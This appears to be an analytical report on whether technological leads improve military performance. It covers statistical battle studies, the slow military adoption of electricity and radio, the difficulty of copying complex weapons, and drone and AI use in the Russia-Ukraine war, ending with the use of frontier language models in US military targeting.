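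Biddle and Long avoided win-or-lose outcomes and the ratings of morale and surprise that Rotte and Schmidt used. The compilers of the battle list had assigned those ratings by judgement. Historians who know which side won may judge its morale to have been high, which would make morale look like a cause of victory.

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz's *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), a test of the modern system, also coded battles as won or lost and concentrated on those that decided the course of a war. This leaves out much of the bloody, indecisive fighting in between. In one case they discuss, China won the Lam Son campaign in its 1979 war with Vietnam, but the Vietnamese fought so effectively that China judged an advance on Hanoi would bring too many losses. Coding the campaign as a Chinese victory omits the losses that help explain why China stopped.

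### Errors and gaps in the battle list

The army's own historians had a poor opinion of the list behind most of these results. In 1984, reviewers checked 159 entries from eight randomly chosen battles and judged 67% wrong and another 18% questionable. The army corrected the list in 1986 and 1987, but its size made a complete check impractical.

A later review by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that 48 of 419 twentieth-century entries duplicated other entries, for example by counting the same fighting once for a whole army and again for its divisions. Biddle and Long removed the duplicates and checked 33 of the remaining values against official histories. Six were off by 20% or more. If the unchecked values are no better, nearly one in five has an error that large.

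Biddle and Long argued that random errors make true effects harder to find but do not create false ones. This is true of errors in the casualty figures. But random errors in an explanatory variable, such as troop strength, tend to shrink its estimated effect, and some of its influence can be wrongly attributed to other variables correlated with it. Findings that troop numbers or weapons do not matter therefore deserve less confidence than the reported results suggest.

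The choice of battles is a more serious problem than the errors. The 381 battles cover only 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century, and by Biddle's count 85% of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany. The Vietnam War appears as a single battle with incomplete data. The compilers never explained clearly how they chose battles, and they gave no sources for their numbers.

The 223 usable battles involve so few countries that they provide far fewer than 223 independent comparisons. Every battle between the United States and Germany in 1944 has almost the same ratio of incomes. The "culture" effect for Christian attackers against Buddhist or Confucian defenders comes only from the United States fighting Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951. The effect for Jewish attackers against Muslim defenders comes only from the Israeli army's record. Without the culture variables,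 the share of variation that Biddle and Long's regression explains falls from 42% to 8%, so most of its explanatory power comes from which countries were fighting each other.

Beckley tried to separate the effect of a country's development from everything else about it by giving each pair of opponents its own variable. This would have shown whether the same pair fought differently as their relative incomes changed. But it raised the number of variables to 64, and no effect remained significant. The data are insufficient for this test.

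### A larger set of casualties

Researchers have since built a replacement dataset for wars with more than two participants. Each side's total casualties give the exchange ratio in a war between two countries, but in a world war the totals do not show who inflicted which losses. The researchers therefore collected casualties for each battle from two reference works and more than 70 university-press books, and averaged the figures when sources disagreed. The dataset covers 1816 to 1990 and has 615 more battles than the cleaned army list.

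The exchange ratios in the data vary so widely that one standard deviation on either side of an even exchange runs from about 0.13 to 7.2, so it is not unusual for one army to suffer seven times the other's losses. The 27% difference associated with twice the income is small compared with this range. Wealth gives armies an edge on average, but it predicts little about any particular battle.

The most lopsided engagement in the data is the British attack on the French fleet at Mers el-Kébir in Algeria in 1940. Britain lost two men and killed more than 1,297, a ratio of 0.002. This is poor evidence of a technological lead, since Britain was attacking its recent ally's fleet in harbour after France had surrendered to Germany.

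The dataset's compilers reran earlier models of war outcomes with exchange ratios in place of victory and defeat, and found no advantage for democracies. Countries with greater material capabilities and better-quality troops achieved better ratios, and countries that fought in rough terrain did worse. The first of these models used 161 cases and explained about a third of the variation. These findings support material explanations more than Biddle's coin-flip results do. But the new data cover casualties, not weapons, and a country's general capabilities are a poor guide to whether its tanks were newer than its opponent's.

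### Recording the weapons themselves

Statistical tests of battles have lacked a record of which army had which technology and when. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* tracks 29 technologies in seven groups (small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, aircraft, helicopters and armed drones) and combines them into an overall level of arms technology for each country. One of the paper's worked examples is the effect of arms technology on interstate war.

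Data like these measure a technological lead better than income per head does because they give it in years, the unit that policy debates use. If one country adopted a type of tank in 1960 and its opponent adopted it in 1970, the first had a ten-year lead. A researcher could match such leads to casualty figures to estimate how much an extra year was worth, and whether it was worth more for aircraft than for rifles.

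National adoption dates would still not show which units had the new equipment. They would, for example, have overstated how modern the US Marines' equipment was in the Gulf War. The effect of a technological lead may also depend on the opponent's skill, as it did in the computer replays of the Battle of 73 Easting. A regression that adds up separate effects for technology and skill would miss this interaction. Researchers would need a measure of how each army fought to detect it, and the standard battle datasets do not contain one.

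### The wars that nobody fought

Better records of weapons and casualties would still describe only the wars that happened, and a government that expects a crushing defeat will often make concessions instead of fighting. Beckley uses this to explain why the materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars. When one side has a clear advantage in resources, war is likely only if the other side has an offsetting advantage, such as greater resolve, so counting victories makes resources look useless.

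A small example shows how large the bias can be. A country has a technology score of −1, 0 or 1 relative to its rival and a skill score of −1, 0 or 1, and all nine combinations are equally common. Its result in a war is the sum of the two scores, so each one-point rise in technology improves the result by 1. The researcher can see technology but not skill.

| Which pairs go to war | Average result with equal technology | Average result with better technology | Estimated value of the technology |
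|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All except those with an expected result of 2 or −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only evenly matched pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, countries with better technology fight only opponents with better skill, and the two advantages cancel out in every war. A regression on these wars would show no effect of technology, even though technology gave the more advanced country the upper hand in every dispute that ended without a war. A list of battles therefore can't show how much the American lead over the Soviet Union was worth in such disputes.

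Selection is weaker when governments misjudge their chances. Beckley follows the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who thought wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. A lead will not deter an opponent that has not noticed it or does not believe in it, so the resulting war can reveal more of the lead's value. Such wars may be a poor guide to rivalries in which both sides follow each other's technology closely.

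Other errors push the estimated effect of technology upwards. Rich countries often have better weapons, better schools and stable governments, and a regression that omits any of these attributes its effect to the others. Nobody knows whether this bias or the bias from selection is larger in the existing data, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

Weaker opponents who expect to lose in open battle may also turn to ambushes, roadside bombs and hiding among civilians, and lists of conventional battles mostly leave out these campaigns. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied wars between governments and insurgents and found that more mechanised armies did worse. Lyall and Wilson argue that soldiers who depend on vehicles and long supply lines have less contact with the local population, and so learn less about who the insurgents are.

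Armies became more mechanised over the twentieth century while much else about insurgencies changed, so those other changes may explain some of this association. The result still limits what the battle studies can show, because they estimate how well an army performs when its enemy accepts the kind of battle that the army's equipment was built for.

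## Electricity and the slow adoption of general technologies by armed forces

Hariri and Wingender can date the adoption of each of their 29 weapons because a government either has tanks or does not, but electricity has no single adoption date. Yet Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired Britain's Defence Research Policy Committee, named the discovery of electromagnetic waves, the aircraft and the submarine as the three great influences on naval warfare in the twentieth century. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) used electricity to work out how a general technology changes the military balance and how long that takes.

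Economists class electricity, the steam engine and the computer as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for a long time and have many different uses across the economy. The screw is used in every industry but does not qualify because it only fastens things together. Most of the gain from a general-purpose technology comes from changing other things to suit it. Factories that merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy, and productivity rose only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant.

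Ding and Dafoe, then political scientists at Oxford, call the military version of this process a general-purpose military transformation. It works through both links from technology to military performance. Armed forces find many uses for the technology, most of them minor, and civilian industry becomes able to produce more weapons.

### From the dynamo to the minigun

The early military uses of electricity were in lighting and the telegraph. French troops used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and an efficient telegraph service helped Prussia mobilise quickly for the same war. The first practical dynamo dates from 1871. By 1898 every fort in New York harbour had dynamos for its searchlights.

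Radio took longer, and its dates give the clearest view of the adoption lag:

| Step | Year | Years after Hertz demonstrated radio waves |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz's demonstration | 1888 | 0 |
| British fleet carries wireless telegraphs | 1900 | 12 |
| First use in war, between Russia and Japan | 1904 | 16 |
| Royal Navy has a patchy worldwide network | 1914 | 26 |
| Aircraft carry radio, to little effect | 1916–18 | 28–30 |
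| German air force has a complete set of radio equipment | 1938 | 50 |

Naval gunnery adopted electricity at a similar pace. The Royal Navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, and by 1914 about half its battlefleet had director firing, in which one trigger fires all the guns at once. Radar, which also relies on Hertz's discoveries, came into wide use only in the Second World War. The American office that coordinated wartime science spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and radar countermeasures.

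Some of the longest lags are partly due to how they were counted. Aeroplanes did not exist until 1903, so for 15 of the 50 years in the last row there was nothing to put a radio in. Ding and Dafoe date the army's adoption of electric gun-firing by the minigun, an electrically powered machine gun that American forces first used in Vietnam. It has little in common with a battleship's fire control, and a different weapon would give a different lag. The naval dates are more reliable and give a lag of roughly 25 to 40 years.

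Resistance from senior officers and a shortage of trained staff caused much of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw that it would let headquarters give orders to a captain at sea. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson to settle the matter. B. A. Fiske, an American naval officer, complained that the navy's best electricians kept leaving for civilian jobs. He proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the United States formed one in 1898, during its war with Spain. Britain set up its Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers only in 1942, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members.

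The effect through industry was slow as well. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, and the big rise in productivity came in the 1920s. Ding and Dafoe credit electrified mass production with much of the wartime output in both world wars. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Electricity was necessary for that, but so were an unlimited budget and a government that directed factories to make aircraft. The comparison cannot separate their effects.

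### What observers expected

Twenty years after the dynamo, writers on electrical warfare mostly expected electricity to be used as a weapon. One publication predicted in 1889 that engines would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and another promised rays of destruction in 1896. Gatling, the inventor of the machine gun, imagined an electrical device so deadly that it would end war. Electricity instead proved most useful for communications. Even Fiske wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", the same year Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

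Ding and Dafoe attribute these mistakes to how general technologies take effect. The effect of a new gun follows fairly directly from its range and rate of fire, but the effect of electricity depended on later inventions, such as the steam turbine that made central power stations practical, and on how navies reorganised themselves around it. The effects of the steam engine had been just as hard to predict, since for decades it was used only to pump water out of mines.

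Their own evidence suggests that foresight was better than they allow. In 1886 Fiske correctly predicted that every warship and fort would soon have a complete electrical system, with dynamos feeding its lights, searchlights and motors. In 1890 the mayor of Kansas City listed gun-laying, torpedo firing, speed measurement and submarine propulsion as things electricity already did for a warship. Informed people saw the uses aboard ship quite well, but they missed those that required many ships and stations to use the technology together, which turned out to be the important ones.

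### Why Russia fell behind

Ding and Dafoe's main claim about advantage is that a general technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis and test it by comparing Britain with Russia.

Russia was often early to put electricity to military use. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian mine school. Russia was also the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat. The army funded research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, which the First World War cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones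 and a handful of Morse machines. German commanders could follow Russian orders by listening in, and captured 100,000 men. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, so Britain led by about 20 years.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe use submarines as a control. A submarine has few uses, and building one takes a small group of specialists. Before the war, Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines, the best of them equal to foreign designs. Its weak point in submarines was again electrical, since it relied on Germany for the engines.

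The control is helpful but not conclusive. Supplying 18 boats with skilled crews is a far smaller job than supplying an army of millions with telephones and signallers, so the difference in scale could explain the contrast as easily as the difference in generality. Beckley's finding that richer countries fight better would also predict a Russian failure at Tannenberg. Germany had a strong electrical industry, yet British radio intelligence still broke its ciphers. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case.

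### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz asks more generally who adopts new ways of fighting. Under his adoption-capacity theory, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to fit.

Who gains from an innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. As the cost falls, more states can acquire them. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up on them. Those navies instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers, or relied on an alliance with the United States.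 Suicide bombing is cheap but requires difficult organisational change. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both successful with older methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure before seeing who adopts a technology. Horowitz uses the age of a terrorist group as a measure of how rigid it has become, but critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, argue that size would be a better measure. If researchers can choose the measure after seeing who adopted, the theory can explain almost any outcome.

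### Copying complex weapons

Waiting and copying might spare a follower all these costs, but Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this worked well around 1900 and works badly now, because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components can clash, and 300 components make about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 make about 45 billion. Software also grew, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

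Complexity makes a technology harder to copy in two ways. First, the copier needs laboratories, test ranges and machine tools that no civilian industry has. The Soviet Union obtained information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines through the Walker spy ring, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Second, much of the know-how is tacit, meaning that engineers have learned it through experience and cannot write it down. The United States lost the ability to make a material for its nuclear warheads after the staff who had made it in the 1980s retired. Recovering that ability took ten years and more than $90 million.

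Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the 1906 battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, within three to five years. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit with 2.3% and 2.45% of their shells. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more access to foreign technology, some of it stolen, but twenty years later its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22. Mauro Gilli added in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its engines were still exploding in ground tests.

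This is one platform, judged in 2019 while China was still improving it. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley objected that much of the technology that matters in war, such as precision munitions, is far easier to master than stealth. Drones also pose a problem for the argument that complexity protects a leader. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away, partly because reliable drones were so hard to build, but the wars since 2022 have revived it.

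### How long a lead lasts

In all three accounts, a country needs more than an example of a technology to have that technology. The support around the device matters more, whether that is an electrical industry, a flexible navy or a team of experienced engineers. The accounts disagree about how long this support protects a leader, and their discussions of the *Dreadnought* show where they differ.

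Gilli and Gilli think Germany caught up quickly because battleships were still simple enough to copy with ordinary industry, such as Krupp's steelworks and the chemical firms that made propellant. They think this is no longer true of the most advanced weapons, where leads now last decades. Horowitz thinks Germany gained because the new ship was such a large advance that it made Britain's huge fleet of battleships outdated, while Germany had fewer ships to replace. On this view, a leader's own breakthrough can shorten its lead. Ding and Dafoe point out that the *Dreadnought* depended on electrical range finding and fire control. If they are right about the role of industry, Germany could follow because its electrical industry was strong, and Russia could not have followed as quickly.

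The sharpest disagreement is over civilian industry, which Ding and Dafoe consider decisive and Gilli and Gilli consider nearly useless for building a modern fighter. Both views can be right about different technologies. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Ding and Dafoe themselves put stealth fighters and aircraft engines in a class with high barriers to entry, and electricity in a class whose benefits spread across the whole economy. A government estimating its lead therefore has to decide which class a technology belongs to.

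### The analogy with AI

Ding and Dafoe think AI is a general technology like electricity. They date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and conclude that, if it follows electricity's pace, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s. They also expect the advantage to go to armed forces with a wide supply of ordinary AI engineers, whereas American debate has focused on access to a few star researchers. An essay in China Leadership Monitor, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, applies similar reasoning to China's economy and attributes an "AI implementation gap" there to regulation, a shortage of skilled practitioners and the slow uptake of earlier digital technologies. In 2018, Horowitz had described the opposite possibility, that AI driven by commercial firms might spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and China, though he also noted that the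 cost of computing power might keep the best systems out of most countries' reach.

The 2050s figure applies only to adoption of AI by nearly every branch. If AI followed the dates for radio from a start in 2012, a navy would first have adopted it in 2024, it would first be used in war in 2028, and a patchy network would exist in 2038. Armies have in fact used AI in combat since 2022. Electricity's record is therefore compatible with important military uses of AI well before the 2050s.

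There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than radio did. A navy had to build each wireless set and install it on a ship, while a new AI model can reach every suitable computer in a force as a software update. AI may also do some of the adapting itself, such as by writing the code that connects it to older systems. Gilli and Gilli argued that machine learning could only complement human creativity in weapons design, but they wrote before language models could produce working software. They also found that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons, so AI could lower one of the barriers they describe. It would help less with turbine blades and test flights. Ding and Dafoe also cite some evidence that general technologies have been taking less time to raise productivity.

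In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think comparisons with electricity understate the danger of AI. They describe superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". But they treat designing military drones as a well-defined technical problem and adapting military organisations to AI as an open-ended one, so their optimism about speed applies much more to invention than to adoption.

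AI is least able to shorten the kind of delay that held up radio in the US Navy, which came from officers' resistance to losing authority. An AI system that recommends targets or moves supplies takes decisions away from particular officers, and they have no reason to accept that just because the software improves. In the Navy, war did more than technology to overcome this resistance, so a force in combat may adopt AI in a few years while one at peace takes decades. Because officers can resist using what a force has bought, purchases are a poor measure of adoption. Ding and Dafoe do not count an army's first dynamo as adoption, and by that standard giving every staff officer a chatbot doesn't count either. Evidence of adoption would be changed routines, such as smaller staffs, new career paths for technicians, or commanders who act on a system's output without having people redo the work.

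The value of a lead in invention also depends on how long adoption takes. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI, but its rival's armed forces adopt new technology in 10% less time. If adoption takes the leader 20 years, the rival saves two years and fields the technology 18 months before the leader. If adoption takes the leader two years, the rival saves only about two and a half months, and the leader fields the technology about three and a half months before the rival.

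## Drones and AI in the wars since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have brought new weapons into use within weeks or months, whereas electricity took decades to be adopted. Ukraine has tried to offset Russia's larger army with Western precision weapons and, since 2023, with huge numbers of cheap drones, which Russia also uses. The war may be the best available test of whether the side with the technological lead performs better, because the same two armies have fought over the same ground while the lead moved between them. Regressions on old battles, by contrast, compare different armies in different decades.

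### What causes the casualties

Most casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war now come from small drones, especially first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using the drone's video feed. After nearly four years of war, *America's Drone Delusion* in Foreign Affairs put small drones' share at up to 70% of casualties in some parts of the front. By mid-2026, the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) put it at about 80% across the whole battlefield. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, also gave 80% in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*. The highest figure is from the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press (2026), which attributes up to 90% of Russian casualties to FPV drones.

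These figures suggest a rising share, but they are not directly comparable because they cover different parts of the front and different kinds of drone, and the last includes only Russians. Lee is one of the Kyiv Independent's main sources, so the two estimates of 80% may have a common origin.

Drones can cause a rising share of casualties without increasing the total. British Defence Intelligence (2025) estimated that Russia had more than 400,000 killed and wounded in 2024 and again in 2025. These rounded totals show no jump, although Ukraine greatly expanded its drone force during 2024. One reason is that drones partly replaced other weapons. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI based on visits to units at the front, explains that Ukraine relied on drones to compensate for shortages of other weapons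 and of soldiers. Shells would have hit some of the Russians whom drones hit in 2025 if Ukraine had had enough shells.

Official counts of drone strikes are even harder to interpret. Ukraine claimed that its drones hit 107,000 targets in December 2025 (Forces News 2026). Its commander-in-chief put total Russian casualties for the year at 416,550, or about 35,000 a month. With about three drone hits for every Russian casualty from any cause, many of the hits must have been on vehicles, buildings or targets that another drone had already struck. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggested, because crews recovered and repaired many damaged guns.

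### Excalibur and the Russian jammers

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to within about four metres of its target. Russian electronic warfare units can drown out the satellite signal with noise or send the shell a false one. Two accounts describe what happened to its hit rate:

| Account | First hit rate | Later hit rate | Time between them | Time for the rate to halve |
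|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, crediting Watling | 70% | 6% | 6 weeks | 12 days |
| Leaked Ukrainian assessments | 55% (January 2023) | 6% (August 2023) | 7 months | 9 to 10 weeks |

Patt (2024), a researcher at the Hudson Institute in Washington, reported the faster decline in testimony to Congress. Kyiv Post reported the slower one, relaying American newspaper reports on confidential Ukrainian assessments of nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. Both could be right. If jammers reached one sector after another, the hit rate in each sector could collapse within weeks while the average for all three fronts fell slowly.

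The leaked data for the later months are incomplete, according to the assessments themselves. The figures are also inconsistent. The reported cost of a successful strike rose sixfold, from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, while the hit rate fell ninefold. At a constant price per shell, the cost should also have risen ninefold, so at least one figure is unreliable. Jamming may not explain the whole decline in the hit rate. Ukrainian crews found the shell slow to program, and Kyiv Post suggests that some may have skipped steps or entered poor coordinates. Some guided munitions that did not use GPS also became less accurate.

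Still, the two accounts agree on the final hit rate. Ukrainian forces responded by abandoning the shell in 2023, according to The Washington Post. The advantage had lasted between six weeks and about seven months.

On the saturating curve from the beginning of the report, a fall from 55% to 6% means that the jammers made the task 19 times harder. If the shell's technical performance doubled every four months, its makers would need 17 months to get back to 55%.

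The American JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, fared better. Its hit rate also dropped within weeks of its first use in Ukraine in February 2023, and some bombs missed by almost a kilometre. The manufacturer then supplied a more jam-resistant version, and Ukraine kept using it.

Patt argued that a weapon's value depends on the speed of such updates. He told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had an efficiency of about 50%, while those that depended on companies to do it struggled to reach 20%. Patt was making the case for faster software procurement and may have chosen striking examples. The units with their own programmers were probably also better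 in other ways.

### How drones got around the jamming

Jammers also disrupt the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In 2024 Ukraine got around this with AI. The pilot picks a target before the drone comes within the jammers' range, and an image-recognition model then steers the drone towards that part of the image. Russia regained the advantage in 2025 by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, according to *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in the US military's journal Joint Force Quarterly.

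The AI step may have mattered less than this sequence suggests. Grossman and Goldman rely on a newspaper report from November 2024. In August 2025 an experienced Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that his pilots avoided automatic lock whenever they could keep the video link, because the lock made them much less effective against most targets. Automatic lock helped mainly against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas, air-defence systems and other drones. The commander's account is better evidence of how the technology performed after a year of use.

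The price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable rose from about $300 to about $2,500 by mid-2026. If the rest of the drone costs $350, the price of a basic radio-controlled model, the total rose from about $650 to about $2,850. Both sides buy most of their cable from China, but Russia depends on it more.

In January 2026 Russia began fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on a large scale. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the terminals extended the drones' range and let Russian forces threaten Ukrainian supply lines. Russia then lost almost all access to Starlink, which Lee called game-changing. The price of cable and the loss of Starlink were both unrelated to how far ahead or behind Russian engineers were. An army can lose technology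 it rents or imports faster than a rival could copy it.

Ukraine also uses drones to shoot down drones. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, and the Ukrainian air force said it shot down or suppressed 1,473 (94%). Interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of Russian attack drones shot down, according to an adviser to the defence minister. One interceptor, the Sting, costs about $2,300, while the long-range drones it is used against cost at least $35,000, or at least 15 times as much.

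### Evolution or revolution

In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Biddle applied his argument about the Gulf War to Ukraine. He held that losses there resembled those of the world wars, and that results still varied with force employment, the skill with which each side used its weapons. Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and their co-authors argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are part of an old contest between hiding and finding, in which air defences and electronic warfare can still protect an army.

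Both works appeared before the huge growth in drone numbers. *Evolution Not Revolution*, published in February 2024 by the Washington think tank CNAS, reached a similar conclusion. It found that drones had given neither side a decisive advantage, partly because both sides kept adapting. Most drones still had human pilots, few were broadly networked, and their small size kept their effects local.

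Watling's interviews and observations provide the strongest recent evidence for continuity. FPV drones do not work in bad weather, carry too little explosive for many targets and are fairly easy to shoot down. Artillery remains fundamental because it works in any weather and despite jamming. Tanks with added armour can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. The best Ukrainian assault units combine all these weapons. Over five to ten days they scout a sector, cut off its supplies, wear down the defenders and pin them in place before sending in infantry under cover of jamming and shellfire.

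Ukrainian officers put losses in successful attacks of this kind at about 5% in favourable terrain and 10% in unfavourable terrain, against up to 50% in unsuccessful assaults without these methods. The comparison is biased because it sets successes with the method against failures without it, and failed attacks are usually bloodier whatever the method. The figures also come from only two commanders, as Watling acknowledges. With those limits, the pattern resembles the computer replays of 73 Easting, where losses varied enormously with the same weapons.

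Drones may also look dominant because the infantry is weak. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, compares them with medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated because the Roman institutions that trained disciplined infantry had collapsed. The essay revises some of its authors' earlier views. The comparison fits Ukraine fairly well, since Watling describes a Ukrainian line short of recruits facing Russian infantry with little training.

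The case for a revolution has also become stronger since Biddle wrote. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that the trends in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in warfare. The most persuasive evidence concerns movement. Neither side has been capable of operational manoeuvre since late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*. Drones endanger any person or vehicle within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front, so both armies have had to spread out. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. In the first 24 days of August 2025, it detected 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front, although Russia has since used more tanks in deliberate attacks.

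Drones no longer have only local effects. Ukrainian drones now regularly hit air defences, fuel and ammunition 20 to 200 kilometres behind the front. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. According to a Ukrainian drone operator, Russian units have moved depots that were 60 to 80 kilometres behind the front back to 100 kilometres or more.

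Several writers think drones have brought a revolution of limited scope. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, published by Defense.info, agrees with the American analyst Michael O'Hanlon that drones have transformed close combat along a static 600-mile front, but questions how far they can replace manoeuvre elsewhere. Fried, writing from a French perspective, calls drone swarms a tactical revolution but thinks countermeasures may end their dominance.

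Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions that Biddle separated in 2004. The systemic question is how a technology changes war for all armies, and the dyadic question is whether the side with the better technology wins. Drones have changed what any army can do near the front, and Biddle's 2023 essay now looks too cautious about that. To find out whether the side with the better drones wins, we need to look at periods when one side was ahead.

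### Did the side ahead perform better?

Lee thinks Russia caught up with Ukraine in drones during 2025 without ever surpassing it, and that this partly explains Russia's offensive successes that year. In 2026 Ukraine pulled ahead again and the Russian advance largely stalled. Ukraine's defence minister counted 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in April 2026. The Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState put Russia's gains that month at 141 square kilometres, which works out to about 250 soldiers killed or seriously wounded per square kilometre.

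The side with the better drones did better, and its results changed when its advantage did, which fits a link between technology and military performance. The monthly casualty count barely changed, however. By the British estimate, Russia was already losing an average of more than 33,000 killed and wounded a month in 2024 and 2025. That estimate includes lightly wounded soldiers and the April count does not, so losses may have risen somewhat. The clearer change in 2026 was that Russia gained so little ground for its losses.

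Other things changed at the same time. Watling had reported before the shift that poor training had been wearing down Russia's infantry for years. RUSI's *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (June 2026) quoted his judgement that Russian combat performance was waning although drone strikes and shelling remained constant. If so, something besides Russian drones must explain part of the decline.

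The Kyiv Independent's own explanations also concern people and organisation as much as machines. Three of the problems it reports affected Russia's drone operators without making the drones technically worse. Over four months, Russia recruited only 16% of the students it wanted as drone operators, according to the same Ukrainian drone operator. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, lowered its entry standards to grow. A new central drone branch took operators from the brigades that had to attack and defend.

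The technological lead therefore has a real effect, but its size can't be estimated. The evidence covers only two swings in one war, most of the figures come from one of the combatants, and skill changed in the same direction as technology.

Russia also obtained Western technology despite sanctions, building its Lancet attack drone with smuggled components that included Nvidia modules for autonomous targeting. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, reports Russia's claim that the Lancet had hit 77.7% of its Ukrainian targets by mid-2024. That figure deserves the same scepticism as Ukraine's claims about destroyed guns.

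### Language models in military operations

The AI in a Ukrainian drone is a small program with one task. In 2026 armed forces also used frontier language models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build. The best-documented case is Anthropic's model Claude in the Maven Smart System, an American military platform that combines intelligence from many sensors. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports, based on press coverage, that Claude helps analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets during operations.

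*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic brought Claude to American intelligence and defence users in late 2024 through the data company Palantir, and in July 2025 it announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute became public in March 2026, when the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu conclude that Claude had become operationally important. The dispute is reasonable evidence that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude freely, but it does not show whether Claude made any operation more successful.

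The Pentagon has also pushed for wider use of AI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that initially offered a version of Google's Gemini, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to build it into their work at once. Grossman and Goldman criticise the department's January 2026 AI strategy for concentrating on the most powerful models. They argue that a good-enough model in use has more military value than a better one still in the laboratory.

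### Faster targeting and better results

AI can clearly speed up intelligence processing, but whether that improves military performance depends on what limits the force. Suppose sensors find 100 possible targets a day, officers can check 40, and the force has enough weapons to strike 30. If software let the officers check all 100, the force could still strike only 30. Ukraine seems to be in this position, since Watling observed that its drone operators can see far more targets than they can hit.

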